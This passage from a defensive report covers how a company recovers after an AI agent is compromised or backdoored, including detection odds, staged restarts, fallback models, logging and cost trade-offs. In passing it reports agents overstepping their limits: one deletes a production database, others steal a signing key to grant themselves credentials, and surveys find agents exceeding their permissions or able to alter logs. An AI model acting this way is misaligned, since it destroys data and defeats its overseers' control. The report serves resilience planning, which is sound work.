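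Another criticism of the guidance, made by Parnes (2026) in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, is that it leaves the organizations that agents harm dangerously exposed. The practices do tell developers to coordinate with affected parties and set up channels for their reports, but these are tasks for the developer, and a victim also needs guidance on its own recovery. The agencies do not appear to have replied to the article, which came out on December 3. A month earlier, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) had listed related future work, including an update to its general incident-response guidance and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. A company like the one in the running example would benefit from both, but they are still only planned.

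### No evidence of tampering

After an investigation, companies often announce that they found no evidence of tampering. How much this means depends on how likely they were to find evidence if tampering had occurred. If nobody kept the logs, investigators could miss tampering that the logs would have shown.

Suppose that before a check the chance of tampering is *p*, and that the check detects tampering with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, then:

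> remaining chance of tampering = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose a company thinks a replacement model is as likely as not to have the same backdoor, perhaps because it came from the same supplier. If a scanner finds 90 percent of the backdoors it was designed for, but only half of plausible backdoors are of that kind, its *d*, the chance that it detects a backdoor if there is one, is 0.45. A clean scan then reduces the chance that the model has a backdoor from 50 percent to about 35 percent. A clean result from a check with a *d* of 0.99 would reduce it to about 1 percent, and the company could fairly call that evidence of no tampering. With a *d* of zero, the chance stays at 50 percent, however long the investigation took.

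A report to the people deciding on a restart should therefore give each check's detection rate along with its result. Comparing a program with an independent rebuild is likely to detect tampering during the build, but watching an agent for a week is unlikely to detect a backdoor, because the trigger may not come up in that time.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes a similar imbalance. One successful route proves that an attack works, but to prove recovery a company has to consider every place where the bad influence could become active again. The survey of 683 papers found little evidence on repairing descendants or on what happens when a repaired agent starts learning again. It recommends continuing to test after the restart, because a single test beforehand cannot show whether the influence will come back.

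### A staged restart

The company can limit what it has to prove by giving the new agent very little access at first. Many of the precautions that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend before an incident also suit a restart, such as giving agents only the access their task needs, restricting them to approved network addresses, and running them on machines that staff discard after one use. A restart for the software company might look like this:

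| Stage | What the agent may do | What has to happen before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Repeat old tasks on a sealed copy of the systems, with no real credentials | Staff can explain every attempt to reach something outside the task |
| Proposals | Read selected live data and suggest changes | Engineers have reviewed 300 suggestions and found nothing suspicious |
| Narrow access | Change one low-risk project through its own account, with passwords that expire daily | Monitoring has caught harmless test violations, and staff have shut the agent down successfully in a drill |
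| Wider access | Work on more projects, added one at a time | Regular reviews continue |

The old agent made 6,000 changes in six months, or about 230 a week. At that pace, a new agent would take about nine days to make 300 suggestions. At half an hour per suggestion, the 15 engineers would take a little over a day to review them.

If the engineers review 300 suggestions and find none harmful, the true rate of harmful suggestions could still be as high as about 1 percent, which would allow up to 60 harmful changes in the next six months. This estimate uses the rule that when *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent, or six harmful changes, would require reviewing 3,000 suggestions, which the agent would need about 13 weeks to produce. Both limits assume that the reviewers recognize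 every harmful change and that future tasks resemble the ones tested. A backdoor is designed to violate the second assumption by activating only on a trigger that the tests are unlikely to contain.

Testing can't establish in a reasonable time that the agent is safe, so the company has to use permissions to limit the damage it could do. Six harmful changes in six months would be a nuisance if the agent could change only the code that draws sales charts, but in the login system they could force the company to start its recovery over. The company should therefore keep the agent away from login code, the build system, logs and backups long after other work has returned to normal, and perhaps permanently. If it then discovered another compromise, it wouldn't have to doubt the tools it needs for the recovery.

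## How does the organization keep working while the model is off?

A staged restart can take months, and the company has to keep serving customers in the meantime. Its ability to work without the agent also affects the earlier stages of recovery, because managers who expect work to halt will put off the shutdown, which lengthens the suspect period.

Suppose a warning arrives that the model may have a backdoor, but there is no proof. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is right, *h* the daily harm from leaving a compromised model running, and *c* the daily cost of stopping it. On average, stopping is worthwhile if:

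> p × h > c

If *h* is $1 million and *c* is $200,000, managers should stop the model once they think the warning is more than 20 percent likely to be right. A fallback that reduces *c* to $20,000 lowers that threshold to 2 percent. These amounts are invented. Early warnings are often weak, so a company with the higher threshold would not act on many of them.

Each working day of delay would also add about 46 code changes to the review, or 23 hours of work. New harm during the delay could add much more work than that. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets between the alert and the first shutdowns.

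### Five fallbacks compared

The costs and times in the table are rough estimates for the software company in the running example.

| Fallback | Set-up cost | Switching time | What it cannot cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier's model | Several weeks of engineering, then regular testing | Hours if it already does some of the work, otherwise weeks or months | Faults that both models share |
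| Self-hosted open-weight model | The same, plus computers and people to run them | Hours if the servers are ready, otherwise days | Tasks that need a more capable model |
| Simpler automation | A day or so per script, plus upkeep | Minutes | Anything the script's author did not foresee |
| Manual work | Written procedures and regular practice | Same day for tasks people have practiced | The agent's volume of work |
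| Reduced service | Agreement in advance on what to suspend | Minutes to hours | The suspended work, which piles up |

A second supplier's model is ready to take over only if it already does some real work. Sending it 5 percent of the agent's tasks would produce about 12 code changes a week, enough to expose broken tool connections and expired passwords before an emergency. The backup model needs its own credentials, since revoking the compromised agent's would otherwise disable both. It must also come from a different model family than the compromised model.

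No supplier can withdraw an open-weight model that the company runs itself, and the company may need one for the investigation anyway. Assuming each AI chip rents for $3 an hour, a server with eight chips costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month if it runs continuously. Renting only in an emergency is cheaper, but there may be no servers available that day.

Simpler automation means ordinary scripts that follow fixed steps, such as running the nightly build or renewing a website's security certificate. They suit routine tasks that the company gave the agent for convenience. If the agent wrote the scripts, somebody has to review them before they are used.

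Engineers can't do all of the agent's work by hand. The agent made about 230 code changes a week, and at four hours each, those would take 920 hours, or 23 full-time engineers. The company has only 15, and it wants them for the review, so manual work is realistic only if the company also reduces service. If one change in ten is urgent, such as a security fix, those changes would take 92 hours a week, which three engineers could manage. The other 12 would then need about 31 working days for the review instead of 25.

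The company will probably use these fallbacks in sequence. On the first day it may not know whether the second model has the same fault, so it makes sense to start with scripts, manual work and a freeze on new features, and to bring in the second model after checking it.

### How long switching takes

Instructions that work well with one model can work badly with another. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), by Sclar, Choi and colleagues, tested prompts that differed only in formatting, such as spacing and punctuation. The accuracy of one 13-billion-parameter model varied by up to 76 percentage points, and a format's performance on one model was only weakly correlated with its performance on another. Those models are old and small, and newer ones are probably less sensitive to punctuation. But *PromptBridge* (2025) found that reusing a prompt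 on a different model often gave much worse results than a prompt written for that model. Its method adapts prompts automatically after calibration on a small set of tasks, so a company could do most of the adaptation in advance.

A replacement model needs the agent's connections to email, code and servers as well as its prompt. Without those connections, it can only advise. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that one US official said 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the company has to replace more than access to a capable model.

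Suppliers may give very little notice. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access that Windsurf, a coding-tool company, had to its Claude models. Windsurf said it had less than five days' warning. It turned to other companies that hosted the same models. That works in a commercial dispute, but not when the model itself is compromised, because the other hosts would be running the same compromised model.

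A year later, a shutdown came without warning. At 5:21 pm on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), complying meant disabling both models for every customer. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls 18 days later and that customers regained Fable 5 the next day.

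This cutoff did little damage because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, as Gartner points out, so few companies could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models also kept working, so customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before. If a backdoor had caused the shutdown, those older models might have been suspect too.

### The Defense Department's move away from Claude

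The US Defense Department had relied on Claude for much longer and took months to replace it. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the military six months to stop using its products. The department feared that Anthropic might alter or restrict Claude, but it did not report finding a backdoor. The case is therefore useful evidence about switching models, but not about repairing the damage a compromised model has done.

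Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes a March 6 memo that required removal within 180 days, by September 2, and a nearly identical April 2 memo that moved the deadline to September 29. The order also took time to reach the people who had to carry it out. The Air Force issued its own version on May 21, and its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice on July 9.

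Meanwhile the military kept using Claude. On March 17 the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products then supporting operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The March 6 memo allowed exemptions for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). In June the department was still testing possible replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

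On September 10, more than six months after Hegseth's announcement, Under Secretary Emil Michael said about 90 percent of classified work had moved. He told Vincent and other reporters that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Officials do not appear to have confirmed that it did, and his figure did not cover contractors' own systems.

A source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude on secure military networks, called installing a new model simple in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* But staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and any replacement needed security approval. Developers had also used Claude to build prompts and workflows for Maven, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and targeting, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). Even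 so, Michael said in September that Maven had switched models months earlier.

Contractors first had to find out where they used Claude. Software companies build on one another's products, so a customer may not know that an application relies on Claude. Breaking Defense notes that even producing an accurate inventory can be complicated. A company with a compromised model would face the same difficulty if its suppliers also used the model.

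An ordinary company should be able to switch faster than the military, where the former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn says installing Microsoft Office can take months. Kahn also told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. But the software company's agent runs builds and administers servers, so the company has more to replace.

The courts did not stop the removal. Anthropic challenged two designations, made under different laws. On August 27 a federal judge in California struck down one of them and the wider ban on doing business with the company, but left the department free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the department could make a "clean break" to avoid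 a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

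Michael has called the military's reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute, and the department now uses several. He had already described leaders' alarm at depending on one provider "without another alternative", as Fortune (2026) reported in March. If the department had already approved a second model and been using it, it could have skipped much of the testing that was still under way in June.

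### When the fallback fails too

A second model is little help if the same event disables both. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many people. Two models rented through the same cloud company could also fail together. Forrester's *Total Recall* warns against relying on a single supplier, but adds that buying from another country only replaces one government's control with another's.

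Engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with the *beta-factor model*. If each of two systems fails with probability *p*, and a fraction *β* of failures come from a cause that disables both, then approximately:

> chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each of two models has a 2 percent chance of being unusable in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.04 percent. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the chance rises to about 0.23 percent, nearly six times as high. Adding a third model with the same weaknesses would hardly help, because shared causes account for most of the risk.

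Teams that work separately can still make the same mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-defense program without working together. They ran every program on a million test cases. Most were very reliable, but two or more failed on 1,255 of the cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. Some cases were harder than others, and different people got them wrong in similar ways.

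AI models show the same tendency. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of test questions with four possible answers, this happened 60 percent of the time, whereas random errors would match only a third of the time. Models from the same supplier agreed more, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their suppliers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, corrected for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy and also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

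These studies measured ordinary mistakes on tests, so they don't show how often two models would have the same backdoor. It could plausibly happen, though, because suppliers collect much of their training text from the same public web. An attacker who published poisoned documents widely might affect several suppliers at once. Keeping one fallback that uses no AI, such as scripts and practiced staff, protects the company against this.

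The switch to a second model can depend on the compromised agent. If that agent administers the servers, it may also maintain the software that sends work to the second model. Someone else should control that software and test it with the first agent turned off.

### Can people take the work back?

People lose some skills faster than others when a machine does the work. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), by Casner, Geven and colleagues, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing failed instruments. A software engineer who has supervised an agent for six months may still write code easily but no longer know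 how the company's systems fit together.

Doctors may become worse at working without AI within months of its introduction. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics that had introduced it to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study was not a randomized trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. The doctors were experienced, which makes the result more worrying if it holds up.

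People who learned a system with AI's help may never have developed the skills to work on it without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an organization would most need from its staff during a recovery.

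None of these studies followed people who had to take over from a compromised agent, but they suggest that a written procedure is not enough. The company could have three engineers a month each spend a day doing urgent work without AI. Over six months, that would take 18 working days and give all 15 engineers at least one turn. If the company has cut staff since adopting the agent, it also needs to know which former employees it could call back, because new contractors wouldn't know its systems.

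Users learn from experience which of a model's answers to double-check. Kahn told Scientific American she worries that after a switch to another model, they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. The company should therefore review the replacement's work more closely in the first weeks, when its engineers are busiest.

### Rules that require an exit plan

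Financial companies in the European Union already have to plan for losing a technology supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires them to have an exit strategy for services that support a critical or important function. They must identify alternatives and plan how to move their data and work to another supplier or back in-house. They must also test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically.

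DORA's definition of a technology service is broad enough to cover an AI model that a bank uses online, although DORA does not single out AI. The rules therefore apply to an AI supplier if the bank depends on the model for something like fraud detection, but the full exit requirement may not apply if staff only use it to draft emails. DORA also lets EU authorities supervise the most important suppliers directly. The authorities' first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through which many banks use AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

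DORA requires contracts to include an adequate transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service. This is useful when a supplier raises its prices or is being wound down. When the model is compromised, the bank wants to stop using it within hours, so its exit plan needs a second version that assumes no transition period.

British regulators require banks to set an *impact tolerance* for each important service they provide to customers, which is the maximum disruption to that service they can tolerate. It always includes a time limit. Since March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios. If a bank's limit for payments is one day and an AI model screens those payments for fraud, the bank needs another way to screen them within a day. The rule applies whatever caused the disruption, so it covers AI failures even though it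 doesn't mention AI.

Britain also has a regime for supervising critical suppliers directly, but the Treasury has to designate them first. In January 2026, a year after the regime began, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any. In its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, the committee urged the government to designate major AI and cloud companies.

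The software company in the running example is not a bank, so neither set of rules applies to it directly. But if it sells important software to banks, they may ask how it would keep that software running without its agent.

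## Which design choices shorten recovery, and by how much?

When people have to review an agent's work by hand, good records usually save more time than any other design choice, because they show which work doesn't need checking. Most other measures reduce only one term of the recovery-time formula given earlier.

| Design choice | What it reduces | Best evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch outside the agent's reach, and credentials that expire after each run | Time to stop | Measured delays for a few services, plus vendors' surveys |
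| Protected logs covering the whole deployment | Time to scope, and the number of changes to review | One well-documented intrusion |
| Staged writes and small permissions | Number of suspect items | Individual incidents |
| Servers built from versioned definitions | Rebuilding time | Hugging Face's recovery |
| Backups that the agent's accounts cannot alter | Time to find a clean point | Ransomware surveys |
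| Rehearsals | Every term | Insurance data on how often breaches happen, but not on recovery time |

No published study appears to compare recovery times at similar companies with and without these measures. Many of the available figures come from companies that sell security products.

### How quickly a company can stop an agent

RockCyber's *The AI incident recovery readiness audit* (2026), a consultant's guide, defines an agent's *time to revoke* as the time from when someone detects a problem until the agent provably cannot act through any of its tools. Few organizations know theirs. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security staff, asked more than 3,400 professionals how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Fifty-six percent didn't know, 32 percent believed they could do it within an hour, and 7 percent said it would take longer. According to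 ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12 percent had a documented shutdown process that they tested regularly, so most of those who said "within an hour" were probably guessing.

Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) surveyed 306 security executives. Twenty-six percent could revoke an agent's access within minutes and 55 percent within hours, while 5 percent could not identify or stop a rogue agent at all. Among companies with the most advanced controls, 50 percent could revoke access within minutes. Okta sells such controls and presents this as a reason to invest in them. But the executives rated their own companies, and the top rating required automated, real-time access controls, so the comparison is partly circular.

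Deleting a credential may not disable it immediately, and even a short delay can matter, since the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, found that some of Google's servers kept accepting deleted keys for up to about 23 minutes. The median was around 16 minutes in ten trials, according to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*. Google at first declined to fix this, then reopened the report in May 2026 as a top priority. Microsoft's access tokens last an hour by default, and its system for withdrawing them early can take up to 15 minutes. Okta's off switch for agents requires an administrator to disable three separate items by hand, and existing tokens keep working until they expire unless the administrator revokes those too.

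Short-lived credentials limit how long it takes to cut off agents' access. If each run gets a credential that lasts 20 minutes, and administrators shut down the service that issues them, every agent loses access within 20 minutes, even if nobody has a complete list of the agents. However, the issuing service has to be out of the agents' reach. OpenAI's agents stole a signing key that let them issue credentials to themselves, so an expiry time would not have stopped them.

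Kyriakos Lambros, who writes RockCyber, argued at a NIST workshop in May 2026 that containment has to target what agents are authorized to do, rather than parts of the network. An agent that works through online services can keep changing customer records after staff have disconnected the server it started on. Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two-thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human* reports that 42 percent of organizations contain agents by shutting down the computing environment they run in, and 49 percent by disabling their identities or tokens. Shutting down the environment alone leaves the agent's credentials valid, so any other copy can still use them.

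Stopping a compromised agent faster shortens a weeks-long recovery by only hours. It is still worth doing, because it limits the harm the agent does after the alert.

### How much the logs can rule out

Good logs can save a lot of time during recovery, as an intrusion at Cloudflare shows. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, describes an intruder who was active in the company's systems from November 14 to 24, 2023. Cloudflare could tell from its logs that the intruder had viewed 120 of 11,904 code repositories, 36 of about 2 million tickets and 202 of 194,100 wiki pages. Engineers could then concentrate on the 76 repositories the intruder had copied, searching them for passwords and for flaws that might help in another attack.

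In case its logs had missed something, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials, ran forensic checks on 4,893 systems and reinstalled every machine in its global network. This occupied a large part of its technical staff from November 27 to January 5, nearly six weeks. An independent investigation by CrowdStrike found no activity that Cloudflare had missed, so the logs seem to have been good enough.

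A company with a compromised model could likewise replace passwords and reinstall servers everywhere, and use its logs to limit the work that needs human judgment, such as reading code. It would have more to check than Cloudflare did, because an agent spends months changing things, whereas Cloudflare's intruder mostly read them.

The intrusion resulted from an earlier, incomplete recovery. After a breach at Okta in October 2023, Cloudflare replaced thousands of leaked credentials but left four unchanged because staff believed nobody used them. The intruder used those four to get in.

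Many companies could not trace an agent the way Cloudflare traced its intruder. A Cloud Security Alliance survey, conducted with the security company Aembit, found that more than two-thirds of organizations cannot clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. In Okta's survey, 21 percent controlled agents' access through shared credentials or accounts with broad permissions. ISACA found that 43 percent of respondents were highly confident that their organization could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators.

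### Limiting what the agent can change

The PocketOS deletion was partly a failure of permissions. Abdelwahab gives the hosting provider Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account. Deletions made through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but the agent used an older programming interface that deleted data immediately. The same command made the backups look unavailable, although Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters.

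Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions through either route, and to backups. Had that been so at the time, PocketOS could probably have undone the deletion in minutes. The delay helps only if someone notices the problem within two days, which is likely for a missing database but unlikely for a subtle flaw in code.

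Narrow permissions still help after six months, because nobody has to search places the agent could not write to. In the earlier example, isolating 40 services took 80 days of work. If the agent had been able to change only ten of them, the work would have taken 20 days.

Investigators should go by the access the agent actually had, since the intended limits may not have worked. In a survey that the security company Zenity commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 53 percent of organizations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. Kiteworks, which sells data-security products, reports in *AI Agent Governance Gap Confirmed by Three 2026 Surveys* (2026) that only 26 percent restrict agents to authorized tasks and data. Neither survey measured whether tighter limits shortened recovery.

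### Rebuilding, replacing credentials and finding a clean copy

*Versioned definitions* are text files that specify how to set up each server, stored with a history of every change. Software can use them to create a new server automatically. Based on Hugging Face's recovery, SANS advises companies to make sure they can rebuild from code in less time than an investigation would take. If the agent wrote some of the definitions, staff have to review them before rebuilding, but a few thousand lines of text are much easier to check than hundreds of running servers.

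Credentials often take longer to replace than they should. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* retested publicly leaked credentials that were known to work in 2022 and found that more than 64 percent still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, attributes this to teams' fear of causing an outage. That fear is reasonable if nobody knows which programs use a credential. Routinely replacing credentials shows what breaks before there is an emergency, and credentials that expired at the end of a run need no replacement.

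Agents can also copy credentials into unexpected places. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2 percent of public commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5 percent of all public commits. If each of the agent's 6,000 changes were one commit, about 190 would contain a secret at the higher rate. People choose what to commit, so the tool may not be the only reason for the difference.

Backups that the agent's accounts cannot alter save time searching for a clean copy, as they do after ransomware. They also have to go back far enough. A company that deletes backups after 30 days has no clean copy to restore if it deployed the compromised agent six months ago, however well it protects its backups.

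### Two designs compared

Suppose an agent has made 6,000 merged changes in 180 days at each of two companies. Each company has 20 reviewers, and each reviewer can check ten changes a day, including time to discuss and correct what they find. Each company can therefore check 200 changes a day, slightly fewer than the 15 engineers in the earlier example.

Design A has shared accounts and poor records, so the company has to review every change. Design B gives each run its own identity and keeps protected logs for the whole period, so the company can narrow its review to 900 changes. Other staff replace credentials and rebuild servers while the reviewers work.

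| Task, in working days | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model | 1 | 1 hour |
| Scope the damage | 10 | 2 |
| Review changes | 30 | 4.5 |
| Replace credentials, at the same time | 10 | 1 |
| Rebuild servers, at the same time | 10 | 4 |
| Verify | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **46** | **About 11.5** |

Only the longest of the three parallel jobs counts:

> A: 1 + 10 + 30 + 5 = 46 days
>
> B: 1 hour + 2 + 4.5 + 5 ≈ 11.5 days

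All the inputs are invented, but the example helps identify which improvements matter. The next table shows Design A with one change, or one set of changes, at a time.

| Improvement to Design A | New total | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
| Replace credentials in 1 day and rebuild in 4 | 46 | 0 |
| Stop in an hour | About 45 | About 1 |
| Scope in 2 days but still review everything | 38 | 8 |
| Review 900 changes but still scope in 10 days | 26 | 20 |
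| Scope in 2 days and review 900 changes | 18 | 28 |
| All of these | About 11.5 | About 34.5 |

Better records therefore provide about four-fifths of the saving. Reviewing only 900 changes shortens the review by 25.5 days but the total by only 20, because replacing credentials and rebuilding each still take ten days. Speeding up those two jobs saves nothing until the records are good, but then it saves another 5.5 days. A company should therefore fix its records first and then speed up both jobs, because speeding up only one would leave the other at ten days.

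Review takes nearly two-thirds of the recovery time under Design A. Under Design B, verification is the longest stage, slightly longer than review. Doubling the number of reviewers would save 15 days under Design A but only half a day under Design B, where rebuilding would then become the longest job. The company using Design B would do better to prepare tests and reference copies in advance, so that verification takes less than five days.

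### If the records cannot be trusted

Design B's advantage shrinks a lot if the agent could have altered the logs. If investigators learn this while scoping, they have to review all 6,000 changes, and the total rises to about 37 days. If they learn it after finishing the recovery, they have to review the other 5,100 changes and verify everything again. That adds 30.5 days and brings the total to about 42 days, only four less than Design A.

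Complete and accurate logs may not be enough to shorten recovery either. With Design B's records, the company might be able to find the runs that encountered a known trigger and the later work that relied on them. A misaligned model has no trigger, so the company may have to review everything and again need 37 days. Small permissions are more valuable in this case because, if most of the changes are in isolated, low-risk services, the company can put off reviewing them and return to normal elsewhere.

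Staff can test the records before relying on them. They might take 300 of the 5,100 changes cleared using the records and compare them with a source the agent could not alter, such as the model supplier's usage records. If they find no discrepancies, probably less than 1 percent of the 5,100 changes, or about 51, have one. This test would catch widespread tampering but could easily miss a few altered entries.

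### What the cyber agencies recommend

On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritize "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the agent in the running example because it administers servers and runs software builds.

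Several of their recommendations would shorten recovery:

- Each agent should have its own identity and keys, and systems should refuse any agent missing from a trusted register.
- Credentials should expire when the job is complete, and agents should not be able to change their own privileges.
- Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should approve any request to delete them.
- Organizations should classify agents' actions partly by how reversible they are, and require approval before high-impact ones.
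- They should be able to return an agent to known-good behavior, and should test their procedures for recovering from a compromise.

This is close to Design B, but returning an agent to known-good behavior does not repair the work it has already done. The guidance contains little about reviewing months of that work and sets no target for recovery time. The agencies acknowledge that agents' logs grow large and repetitive, which makes relevant entries hard to find. A company that follows the advice on logging could still spend ten days on scoping if nobody has practiced searching the logs.

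### What the measures cost

Agents work more slowly when they have to wait for approval. If 5 percent of the 6,000 changes needed it and each took ten minutes, approvals would use 50 hours of staff time over six months. The agents could lose more time than that, since one that asks at six in the evening may be idle until morning.

Short-lived credentials have drawbacks too. Microsoft experimented with shorter token lifetimes and found that they made services less reliable and more annoying to use without eliminating the risk, according to its *Continuous access evaluation*. Every renewal also depends on the issuing service, so an outage there would stop every agent. Separate credentials take work to set up. At 43 percent of organizations, authentication and credential handling take one to ten days of engineering for a typical agent, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*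 (2026). At that rate, a company with 20 agents would need 20 to 200 days of engineering.

Keeping daily backups is much cheaper if the company stores only what changed each day. If it has 10 terabytes of data and 1 percent changes daily, 180 full copies would take 1,800 terabytes, but one full copy plus the daily changes would take about 28. At $20 per terabyte a month, storage would cost $560 a month instead of $36,000. A company whose data changes faster would pay more.

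Privacy is a harder problem with long-term logs. They can contain customers' messages, employees' questions and passwords, so they attract thieves, and European law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A company could keep records of who changed what for years but the full text of conversations for only a few months. However, investigators need the full text to search for a trigger, so one compromise is to encrypt the older text and require two people to approve each search.

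Using a second supplier requires set-up and testing, and it gives another company access to the same data. A second supplier is easier to justify for an agent that customers depend on every day than for one that drafts internal reports.

### Would the money do more good in prevention?

Preventing a compromise avoids the whole loss, including harm that no recovery could undo. The evidence for prevention is also better. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) compared companies' security measures with their insurance claims. Making networks harder to attack, monitoring individual computers, keeping logs and training staff were each more strongly associated with fewer breaches than incident planning was. Companies that held regular drills were 13 percent less likely to suffer a serious cyber event, but they may have been more careful in other ways too.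 The study did not measure recovery time.

However, nobody can yet test a model well enough to rule out a backdoor or a hidden aim, and Marsh's evidence mostly concerns conventional attacks. Recovery measures help whatever the cause, but they may be neglected. RockCyber cites a catalog of about 239 AI security products, of which roughly 194 offer protection and two offer recovery. Lambros, who sells advice on this problem, says vendors offer what they can attach from outside, such as filters and scanners, whereas undoing an agent's work requires access to a company's internal systems. The product count is weak evidence about spending, though, because much recovery work depends on ordinary backups and a company's own engineers.

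A little algebra helps to decide between them. Let *I* be the harm from a compromise that nobody can undo, *c* the cost of each day of recovery and *T* the recovery time in days. Suppose prevention would stop a fraction *a* of compromises, and better design would cut recovery time by a fraction *b*. For the same money, better design is the better purchase if:

> b × cT > a × (I + cT)

The chance of a compromise multiplies both sides equally, so it cancels out. This helps because nobody knows that chance, but a company still needs to estimate it to decide how much to spend in total.

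Moving from Design A to Design B cuts recovery time by 75 percent. At $100,000 a day, a 46-day recovery under Design A costs $4.6 million, so Design B saves $3.45 million. If the agent writes code and the irreversible harm is $500,000, prevention would have to stop about 68 percent of compromises to save as much. If the agent can release medical records or send large payments, and the irreversible harm is $50 million, prevention would have to stop only about 6 percent.

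Prevention is therefore the better choice for agents that move money, handle secrets or control machinery, while recovery works better for agents that have made thousands of changes to code, documents or server settings, because the company can restore or replace nearly everything. Limited permissions and good logs help with both, so it makes sense to start with them.

### A recovery exercise

A company can replace the guesses in these calculations with measurements from its own recovery exercise. The exercise starts when someone announces that the model has been untrustworthy since a chosen date, such as 180 days ago. RockCyber recommends starting the scenario after the harm has happened, so that the team practices recovery instead of detection, which it has probably rehearsed already. Staff work on copies of the systems where they can and time each task separately.

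| Task | The clock stops when | What to use in the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Its old credentials fail everywhere | One low-risk agent, shut down for real |
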